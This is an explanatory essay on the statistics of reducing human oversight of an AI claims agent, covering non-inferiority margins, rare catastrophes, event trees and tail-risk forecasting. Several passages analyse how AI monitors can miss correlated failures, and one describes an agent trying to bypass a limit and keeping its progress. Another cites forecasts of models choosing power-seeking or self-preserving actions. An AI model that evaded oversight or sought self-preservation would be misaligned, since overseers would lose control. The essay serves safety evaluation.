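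Changing the margin once the base rate is known can raise the chance of a false pass. In simulations by Quartagno and colleagues, adjusting an absolute margin in this way raised that chance from 2.5% to about 4% in some cases, even though the researchers had fixed the adjustment rule beforehand. A margin chosen after seeing the results would be much harder to defend.

A relative margin also doesn't show the total harm. Suppose a hundred insurers adopt the same agent and together decide 10 million claims a month. At a harm rate of 0.4%, a 25% increase means 10,000 more harmful errors a month. An absolute margin of 0.1 percentage points allows the same number, because it is also a rate. Each customer's risk is no higher than if only one insurer used the agent, which is an argument for keeping the same margin. But the courts, hospitals and ombudsmen must deal with a hundred times as many extra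 errors as they would from one insurer. To hold the total increase to 100 a month, the insurers would need a margin of 0.001 percentage points, or 0.25% in relative terms.

### Should savings buy a wider margin?

The FDA allows a wider M2 if the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA draft does not let researchers widen the margin for advantages they only assume when planning the trial. Regulators may still accept a modest loss of benefit in the overall assessment, but only after the trial has demonstrated the advantage.

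The claims example illustrates the case for the European rule. Suppose the insurer doubles its margin because the freed reviewers will investigate complaints. The cut passes, but six months later the finance department eliminates the reviewers' jobs. Customers have then accepted more errors without getting the promised benefit. The European rule would have the insurer keep its original margin and separately test whether complaints are resolved faster or more accurately. Drug researchers often omit this step. Totton and colleagues found that only about a third of trials were large enough to test the added benefit properly.

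The EMA draft also objects to choosing a margin just because it is achievable. If no feasible trial can rule out a meaningful loss, researchers should admit that they can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard. The FDA is more flexible. It acknowledges that margins often preserve only 50% of the existing drug's benefit, partly because showing that more is preserved would require impractically large trials. One argument for this flexibility is that a stricter rule might prevent useful drugs from ever being tested against existing ones.

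Suppose the insurer can spare only 20,000 claims for each group. If the lighter review were harmless, the trial would still probably fail with a margin of 0.1 points, but it would have about a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.2. By choosing 0.2, the insurer would accept up to another 100 errors a month because its trial was small. It would do better to keep the margin at 0.1 and report that the trial is too small to show whether the lighter review meets it.

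One way to check a margin is to ask whether a gain of the same size as the loss it allows, or smaller, would count as an important advance. If so, Fleming argues, it is inconsistent to call the loss acceptable. For example, if the insurer would gladly pay for software that prevented 50 harmful errors a month, it can't treat 100 extra errors a month as negligible.

Still, savings influence people whether or not the margin accounts for them. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) describes a trial that compared Avastin, a cheap drug for eye disease, with the much more expensive Lucentis. Before anyone had seen the results, some critics thought the margin of five letters on an eye chart was too generous. Many doctors had already switched to Avastin because it cost less.

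### Replacing the test with an expected-loss calculation

Some economists would base the decision directly on the benefits and drawbacks of each option. In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, Manski (2019) argues that statistical decision theory should replace hypothesis tests when a study is meant to guide the choice of a treatment. Decision theory assigns a loss to each possible result of each option. A common rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

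Let N be the number of claims a month, d the increase in the harm rate, H the cost of one harmful error, and B the monthly benefit of the cut. The cut is worthwhile if N × d × H is less than B, which means that the break-even increase is

d = B / (N × H)

If each review costs $5, leaving 80,000 claims unread saves $400,000 a month. If each harmful error costs $4,000, that saving covers 100 errors, and the break-even increase is 0.1 percentage points. At $20,000 per error, the break-even increase falls to 0.02 points. The insurer's margin therefore implies a price for harm even if no one has written it down, and stating that price lets other people challenge it.

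The freed time can also count toward B, but the insurer can't count it twice. The insurer saves the reviewers' wages if it dismisses them. If it moves them to complaints, it saves no wages, and B is the value of the errors they prevent there. The move would be worthwhile if, for example, they prevented 150 errors a month in complaints and 100 more equally serious errors a month got through in claims.

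An expected-loss calculation can also lead to a different decision from the same data. Suppose a trial estimates an increase of 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.15, so the cut fails the non-inferiority test. At $4,000 an error, the cut has an expected cost of $200,000 a month and saves $400,000, so keeping full review would waste $200,000 a month on average. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) explain that a hypothesis test can itself be derived as a special case of decision theory. With fixed penalties for each kind of mistake and no prior opinion about d, the 2.5% rule amounts to treating a wrongful cut as 39 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to cut. That ratio may be right for urgent operations but is hard to defend for small reimbursements.

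Some evidence suggests that the ordinary standard requires more data than a decision needs. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reanalysed a completed trial as if it had recruited fewer patients. The significance test failed more often as the sample shrank, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed. However, that decision was easy because the treatment saved money and improved health, whereas an oversight cut usually saves money by accepting some harm.

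The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the insurer includes only the compensation it pays, and only one wronged customer in five complains. Its cost per error might then be $800 instead of $4,000. Abolishing review would save $500,000 a month and add 600 errors, which would cost the insurer $480,000. Abolition would appear worthwhile because the calculation leaves out most of the harm to customers. A margin that customers have agreed to is harder to manipulate in this way.

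### When one outcome is catastrophic

Expected loss has an advantage over a simple harm rate when some errors are far worse than others, because it can weight errors by severity. A harm rate counts a delayed reimbursement and a refusal that causes a death as one error each.

Suppose the cut brings a net gain of $200,000 a month after ordinary errors, but slightly raises the chance of a disaster that costs $2 billion, such as a fault that cancels treatment for thousands of patients before anyone notices. The gain disappears if the added risk is 1 in 10,000 a month. At 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $20,000 a month and the cut looks sensible, but at 1 in 1,000 it is $2 million, ten times the gain. No trial the insurer could run would distinguish these risks, so the decision depends almost entirely on an estimate that has to come from somewhere else.

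Manski (2025), in *Treatment with Data from Statistically Imprecise Trials*, compares three rules for deciding under such uncertainty. In the example, suppose the added risk could be anything from zero to some worst plausible value:

- A Bayesian averages over the possible risks and makes the cut if the average is below 1 in 10,000.
- The maximin rule chooses the option with the better worst case, so it permits the cut only if the worst plausible risk is below 1 in 10,000.
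- Minimax regret limits how far the choice can fall short of the best one in hindsight. It permits the cut if the worst plausible risk is below 2 in 10,000.

The three rules differ less than they seem to, because all of them depend on someone's judgment of which risks are plausible. A manager who wants to reduce oversight can satisfy any of them by choosing a low enough estimate of the risk.

Treating the catastrophe as infinitely bad does not solve the problem. Any increase in its probability, however tiny, would then outweigh every possible saving, so the insurer could never reduce a check that might prevent it. But if the reviewers freed by a cut made the catastrophe even slightly less likely by watching for system-wide faults, the same arithmetic would justify the cut no matter how many ordinary customers were harmed.

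## How many cases are needed when serious harm is rare?

The insurer could measure a change in the rate of common errors within a few months, but measuring a change in the rate of catastrophes could take centuries. This is because a trial's precision depends mainly on how many harmful events it records, and only indirectly on how many claims it covers.

### Sample size for common errors

The rule for passing the test determines how large the trial must be. The cut passes if the estimated increase in harm plus 1.96 standard errors is below the margin M. Suppose that the lighter review changes nothing, so both groups have the same harm rate p. With n claims in each group, the standard error of the difference is

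SE = √[ 2p(1 − p)/n ]

The estimate varies around zero, and 80% of the time it falls below 0.84 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the trial needs M to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

With a harm rate of 0.4% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, each group needs about 62,500 claims. Auditors have to establish the outcome of every claim, so they audit about 125,000 claims to save 80,000 reviews a month. If an audit costs $5, the same as a review, the audits cost $625,000 and the savings cover that in under two months. But finding out what happened to a customer takes longer than reading a claim. At $50 an audit, the total is $6.25 million and the savings take about 16 months to cover it. The developer may have replaced the agent by then.

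The calculation also assumes that the cut doesn't raise the harm rate. If it raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points, half the margin, the trial needs about 266,000 claims in each group for an 80% chance of passing. It would also need more claims if the insurer switched whole teams of reviewers instead of assigning individual claims.

Testing only the claims affected by the cut can make the trial much smaller. People read the riskiest 20% of claims, the flagged ones, under both arrangements, so those claims add noise but little information about the cut. Suppose the flagged claims contain 95% of the agent's harmful errors. The cut would then raise the overall harm rate by 0.03 percentage points. A trial of all claims would need about 132,000 in each group. A trial of only the unflagged claims would need about 9,000, or somewhat more with a method suited to such small error counts. However,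 the smaller trial would not show whether reviewers treat the flagged claims differently once they have fewer claims to read.

A trial needs more claims when harm is rarer. If a better agent lowered the harm rate under full review to 0.04% and the insurer kept a relative margin of 25%, the trial would need about 628,000 claims in each group, ten times as many as before. In each trial, the auditors would find about 500 harmful errors across its two groups.

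### What a clean record rules out

For the rarest harms, the insurer may have no events to count. Suppose that each claim has a probability ε of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that N claims all pass without one is (1 − ε)^N. If that chance is very small, a clean record is evidence that the true rate is below ε. To find how many clean claims are enough, set the chance equal to a small number δ:

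(1 − ε)^N = δ, so N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, N is about 3/ε. Equivalently, after N cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three.

Taneja and Weber use the exact formula to decide when an AI agent may act without approval. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 clean approvals, and ruling out 0.5% takes 598. In their scheme a rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent that fails 5% of the time would need an average of 392 approval decisions to reach 59 clean approvals in a row. The resets also weaken the guarantee, because such an agent has only a 5% chance of passing on its first attempt but will eventually pass if it can keep trying.

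A low failure rate per action can still mean frequent failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that at 0.5%, an agent has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions. The risk can grow faster still if an agent keeps its partial progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed ten tests of each step. In its calculation, the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence, for at least 169 later attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

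Suppose the insurer expects one catastrophe, such as a mass cancellation of treatments, in ten million claims. To show that the rate is no higher than this, it needs 30 million claims without a catastrophe, which would take 25 years at 1.2 million a year. It would probably fail unless the agent were much safer than required, because at a rate of exactly one in ten million, 30 million claims would contain three catastrophes on average. For an 80% chance of seeing none, the true rate would have to be about one in 134 million.

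### Comparing catastrophes under two arrangements

A clean record puts an upper bound on the catastrophe rate under one oversight arrangement, but it does not show whether reducing oversight raised that rate. For rare events, the margin can conveniently be stated as a rate ratio, m. For example, m = 1.5 means reducing oversight must not raise the rate by 50% or more.

If the two groups have x₀ and x₁ events, the standard error of the logarithm of their rate ratio is approximately √(1/x₀ + 1/x₁). With groups of equal size, no true difference and D events in total, each group has about D/2 events and the standard error is 2/√D. As before, an 80% chance of passing requires the margin to be 2.80 standard errors away, so

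D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln m)²

The number of claims is D divided by the event rate.

| Largest increase to rule out | Events needed | Claims needed at 0.4% harm | Claims needed at one catastrophe in ten million | Years for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (m = 1.2) | 945 | 236,000 | 9.5 billion | 7,900 |
| 50% (m = 1.5) | 191 | 48,000 | 1.9 billion | 1,600 |
| 100% (m = 2) | 66 | 16,500 | 660 million | 550 |

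The insurer could rule out a doubling of ordinary errors in less than a week, but ruling out a doubling of catastrophes would take 550 years. About 66 catastrophes would have to happen in that time even if the cut in oversight were harmless, and any organisation would stop the trial long before then.

### Engineers reached the same limit in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers would therefore wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

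Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the problem as a prediction. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a clean period of length t₀, the chance of another clean period of the same length is one half. After 25 clean years, for example, the insurer would have only an even chance of another 25.

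The observer may have other evidence, such as a careful design or a good record with similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it would have to be extremely strong. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have believed something close to that before the test began. A record of past successes adds little. If a development method has worked on all of n earlier projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the probability that it will work on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which is far too low for life-critical software.

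Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs another long run without failures. An AI agent that its developer updates every few months would never complete the 25 years.

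Simulation can partly solve this problem. Butler and Finelli calculated that the necessary tests for a program that receives one input a day would take about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, which processes many inputs a second. But a claims agent doesn't have that constraint, and the insurer could run 30 million simulated claims on many computers at once.

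In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much larger simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test setup is realistic and whether the method for judging each output is correct. For the insurer, a simulation is useful only if it includes the circumstances that cause a catastrophe and something reliably detects the catastrophe when it happens. Littlewood and Strigini also denied others' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford.

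### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of this arithmetic because companies have now driven them far enough to compare the predictions with real data. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse. It would need about 11 billion miles to show, with 80% power, that they were 20% safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance. Showing the same improvement in reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles.

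Kalra and Paddock noted that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles if driverless cars were in fact safer than human drivers. By their formula, if the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a company could rule out a 10% increase in deaths with about 5 billion miles of driving. That is less than half the distance needed without the 10% margin, but still far more than any test fleet could drive.

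The number of years needed also depends on fleet size. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, asked why RAND assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, a company could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would already be on public roads, so the evidence would arrive after the decision to release them. Another contributor thought it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence a developer has already justified by other means, since nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions.

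Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (55 fewer). This implies about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% interval for a count of 3 extends only to about 9, still far below 58. Showing a very large improvement therefore takes far less data than showing the 20% improvement that RAND considered.

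The data are much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Waymo's most severe category covers crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, so the 95% reduction could consist mostly of injuries. At the national average rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. That distance is also still just below the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need to drive.

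The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own data to the end of 2025 show fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Austin too, but they cover a different outcome and a longer period. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply to other roads.

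These comparisons also don't measure the effect of reducing oversight. During testing, a trained operator usually sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Removing that operator reduced oversight, but Waymo and the Insurance Institute compare driverless cars with ordinary human drivers. A driverless car could be much safer than a human driver and still have more crashes than the same car with an operator on board. To measure the effect of removing the operator, a company would need to compare its own cars with and without one.

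### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred independent tests

A hundred insurers using the same agent could pool 10 million claims a month, reaching 30 million in three months and 660 million in five and a half years. Pooling provides evidence faster if catastrophes depend on the details of individual claims, such as a rare combination of drugs, because a larger sample includes more of those combinations. Most of this advantage disappears if one cause affects every copy of the agent at once.

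Suppose the developer updates all copies every month, and one update in a thousand has a fault that causes a catastrophe on one claim in 10,000. The average rate is still one in ten million. If failures were independent, 30 million pooled claims would have a 5% chance of containing no catastrophe. Because all copies share the same faults and the claims cover only three updates, the chance is 99.7%. To show that fewer than one update in a thousand has such a fault, the insurers would need about 3,000 updates without a catastrophe, which would take 250 years. Adding insurers would barely shorten this wait, and it would greatly increase the damage from a faulty update. With a hundred insurers, such an update would cause about 1,000 catastrophes in a month unless someone stopped it.

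Multiplying failure rates is also risky when failures share a cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden condition that makes an agent succeed at every step of a dangerous task. If the condition is present 1% of the time, testing each step in isolation would show a success rate of 1%. Multiplying the rates for two steps would suggest that both succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but because of the hidden condition, both succeed once in 100.

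Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculated the chance of system failure for three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

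Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams work entirely separately, because the versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs, much as the insurer's agent and reviewers both do worse on hard claims. For the same reason, an insurer that replaces its reviewers with three AI monitors, each missing 10% of errors, can't assume that only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. It has to measure how often all three miss the same error, and for catastrophic errors it again has too few cases to do so.

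### When the average loss is misleading

The insurer could instead compare the average loss per claim under the two arrangements. This accounts for severity, but an average can be badly misleading when a few losses dominate it.

Suppose a catastrophe costs $2 billion and happens once in ten million claims. It adds $200 to the average cost of a claim, while ordinary errors at $4,000 each add only $16, so the true average is $216. But about 89% of years contain no catastrophe, and the average in those years is about $16. In a year with one catastrophe, it is about $1,680. No single year gives an average close to the true one. The confidence interval from a year without a catastrophe does not reflect the missing risk, because its width depends on the variation in that year's data, which contain no $2 billion loss.

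The problem is worse when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that losses become rarer only slowly as their size increases. In a common model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α) for large x, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Halving the typical error of the average takes four times as many cases for ordinary data, but about 64 times as many at α = 1.2. At α = 1 or below, the mean of the loss distribution is infinite, so the average of the observed losses never approaches a fixed value, no matter how many claims the insurer collects.

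Losses cannot exceed the value of everything the agent can affect. But if that limit is far above any loss the insurer has seen, it does little to stabilize the average loss. Estimating α from smaller losses also requires assuming that the largest losses follow the same curve. The insurer can lower the limit without estimating α, for example by requiring a person to approve further cancellations once the agent has cancelled a set number of treatments.

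## Can smaller incidents or stress tests stand in for catastrophes?

An insurer that can't wait centuries to count catastrophes can instead count precursors, the more frequent and less serious events that seem to lie on the path to a catastrophe, or it can provoke failures in tests. Similarly, when strokes or deaths would take too long to accumulate, medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure.

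### What a stand-in has to predict

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute that researchers expect to predict a treatment's effect on what patients care about. A companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, sets two conditions for a surrogate. Patients with worse surrogate results should have worse outcomes, and treatments that change the surrogate more should also change the outcome more.

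The first condition is not enough. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood glucose in a well-run trial but later left the European market. Similarly, even if teams with many small errors also have more serious ones, small errors can stand in for serious ones only if a change in oversight moves both together. To show this directly, the insurer would need data on many past changes in oversight, each followed by enough catastrophes to count, and with those data it wouldn't need a stand-in.

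Surrogate endpoints are harder to justify in non-inferiority tests, which allow some loss on the endpoint they measure. *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* found that only 31% of such trials of cancer drugs used overall survival as their primary endpoint. According to the review, patients can't weigh a loss on a surrogate if nobody can estimate how much survival they would lose. A margin that allows 25% more precursor incidents has the same defect unless someone can estimate how many more catastrophes would result.

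Suppose the insurer's agent can cancel treatments in bulk, for example when a hospital closes. About once in ten years, it wrongly cancels thousands at once. Reviewers see the cancellations pile up in their queue and stop 99% of these orders. The insurer replaces the reviewers with a monitor that scores each claim separately. The monitor catches as many ordinary errors as the reviewers did, but it can miss a wrongful bulk cancellation because each cancellation looks normal on its own.

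| | Reviewers | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful errors | 400 a month | 400 a month |
| Wrongful bulk orders by the agent | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| Share of those orders missed | 1% | 100% |
| Catastrophes | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10 years |

A large trial of ordinary errors would pass this change, and the trial would be right about ordinary errors. Catastrophes would nevertheless become a hundred times as frequent. If f is how often the agent makes the dangerous mistake, and m₀ and m₁ are the shares that the old and new oversight miss, then

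Added catastrophes = f × (m₁ − m₀)

Some stand-ins mix these quantities. Companies that test driverless cars report how often the human supervisor takes over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using this rate to measure safety. The rate falls when the car improves, but also when the supervisor stops noticing danger, and a better car tends to make supervisors less alert. A drop in interventions by the insurer's reviewers would be just as ambiguous.

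### Multiplying precursors through an event tree

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. The frequency of an accident along one path is

Accident frequency = λ × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

where λ is how often the first event happens and each q is the chance that the next safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has applied event trees to reactor mishaps since 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts searched about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and selected 169 precursors, such as a complete failure of a safety function. They estimated the probabilities from the plants' records and allowed for the chance that operators would fix the problem in time. The resulting estimate was 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years.

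The analysts found another 58 precursors for 1980 and 1981, so a count of precursors alone would have shown no improvement. But the estimated frequency of core damage fell about fourteenfold, to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, because some systems had become more reliable, plants had added protective features, and failures were less closely linked.

Events that are counted equally can also differ greatly in severity. The programme now includes events that raise the probability of core damage by as little as one in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) attributes about 65% of the total risk to two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024.

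In the claims example, suppose the developer ships one faulty update a year, one in ten of these leads to a wrongful bulk order, and reviewers miss 1% of such orders. The tree gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 catastrophes a year. The monitor would miss all such orders, so replacing the reviewers with it changes the last factor to 1 and raises the rate to 0.1 a year. The number of faulty updates, which the insurer might have used as its precursor, stays the same.

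The tree is useful mainly because it breaks a rate the insurer can't measure into factors it can measure. Learning from real events how often reviewers miss a bulk order would take millennia, but the insurer could seed orders and show a miss rate below 1% if reviewers caught about 300 in a row.

The multiplication relies on each q being conditional on the earlier failures and on the tree containing every important path. One check is whether real incidents fit the tree. Sattison notes that the risk models may be inadequate if notable events do not fit them. In 1990 the nuclear analysts identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically analyse. They also changed their models and selection rules so often that Sattison advises against inferring a long-term risk trend from their reports.

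The nuclear programme has reliable data because the law requires plants to report incidents and resident inspectors would notice omissions. The insurer's record of near misses, however, depends on the reviewers it wants to cut.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A developer can also look for rare failures before releasing a model. A prompt that produces a safe answer on the first try may produce a harmful one on the ten-thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each prompt and use the highest values to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. Their main method has four steps:

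1. Take a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, and measure the probability p that each one elicits the behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, so that ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The worst prompt in n should score about −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

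On this line, the exponent of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 causes a wrongful bulk order with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no such order.

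The method assumes that the extreme scores keep following the line and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption by forecasting results for held-back prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

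They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had pushed that probability above one half. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000 or tested a change in the kinds of prompts.

An error of a factor of ten is tolerable for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear at all, but too large for a margin that allows a 50% increase. The forecasts are also unreliable for comparing models. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models would generate the more dangerous prompt for a fixed budget. The choice was right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

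*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures small probabilities with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results to match the original. They can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer.

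These methods mainly help estimate f, the agent's own failure rate. A forecast that the agent will order wrongful cancellations within its first year would be a good reason to keep the reviewers. The insurer could also run the agent and an automated monitor together and forecast how often a harmful order gets past both. The insurer can't test human reviewers this way, because they would recognise the case long before they had seen it ten thousand times.

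### Splitting a long task into steps

Some catastrophes require an agent to complete several steps in order. Evaluators can start the agent at each step separately and multiply the success rates. If each of four steps succeeds 10% of the time, the whole task succeeds about once in 10,000 runs. Running each step 100 times, however, would give about ten successes per step.

The method can be useful even when the agent never succeeds. In the four-step test that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed, two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every step. If every step has the same success probability p, the chance of a model failing all 40 runs is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which drops to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. The highest plausible chance of completing all four steps is therefore 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. It would take about 61,000 complete runs, all failing, to rule out a higher chance with the same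 confidence.

The risk over many attempts is much lower if every failure sends the agent back to the start. Its chance of finishing within B attempts at individual steps is then at most

(B − 3) × p⁴

because the final unbroken run of four successes can end in B − 3 places. With p at 8.8%, this gives the earlier limit of 169 attempts for a 1% risk. An agent that keeps its progress reaches that risk much sooner, because its successes need not be consecutive.

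This difference matters for oversight because the response to a failed attempt can determine whether the agent keeps its progress. Suppose reviewers who catch an agent trying to bypass a limit investigate and revoke its access, whereas a filter only blocks the one action. Replacing the reviewers with the filter could let the agent keep its progress, even if both catch the same share of attempts. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' certificate needs about 1,200 failed tests if the agent loses its progress and 16 million if it keeps it.

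Multiplying the success rates of individual steps relies on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Their tests of individual steps can't check this, but evaluators can check it on easier tasks by comparing the product with the success rate over complete runs. They cite work by Højmark and others which found that step-by-step estimates can be too low. The agent might also learn from failures or find a route that skips a step.

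A related technique, multilevel splitting, finds the intermediate stages automatically. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to a language model's internal activations. The estimate is unbiased only if a fitted statistical model describes those activations correctly. The researchers suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk.

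The insurer could use a chain of steps to put an upper limit on f. If one step is getting past the reviewers, seeded errors could provide its probability, and the result would cover the agent and its oversight together.

### Adding engineering evidence to a clean record

A clean record alone would have to cover 30 million claims to show that catastrophes happen no more than once in ten million claims. The insurer may have other evidence, such as a simple, thoroughly checked program that blocks large batches of cancellations. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the record, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the record begins. Few people can justify a prior in that much detail, and its details can determine the result when the record contains no failures.

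Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have developed, requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits these beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

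Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n cases without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above p. Among rates above p, those closest to p are the hardest to rule out with a clean record.

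Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to driverless cars. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the company needs 69 million miles without a death to make the assessor 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. It would need 275 million miles if the assessor relied on the clean record alone, and 476 million if the assessor started out only 10% confident.

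The insurer could do the same. If it starts out 90% confident that catastrophes happen at most once in a billion claims, about 7.5 million claims without a catastrophe would give it 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten million. That would take a little over six years instead of 25. If it started out only 10% confident, it would need about 43 years.

The saving is only as reliable as the evidence for the 90%. One way to check that figure is to see what fraction of programs that engineers verified equally carefully later turned out to have a dangerous fault. The data also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, even when they try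 to use the logs cautiously.

A version of the method covers changed systems, but the insurer can't use it to prove that an oversight cut is non-inferior, because the calculation starts from the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new one needs about 19 million more if that confidence is 99%, and 170 million if it is 80%.

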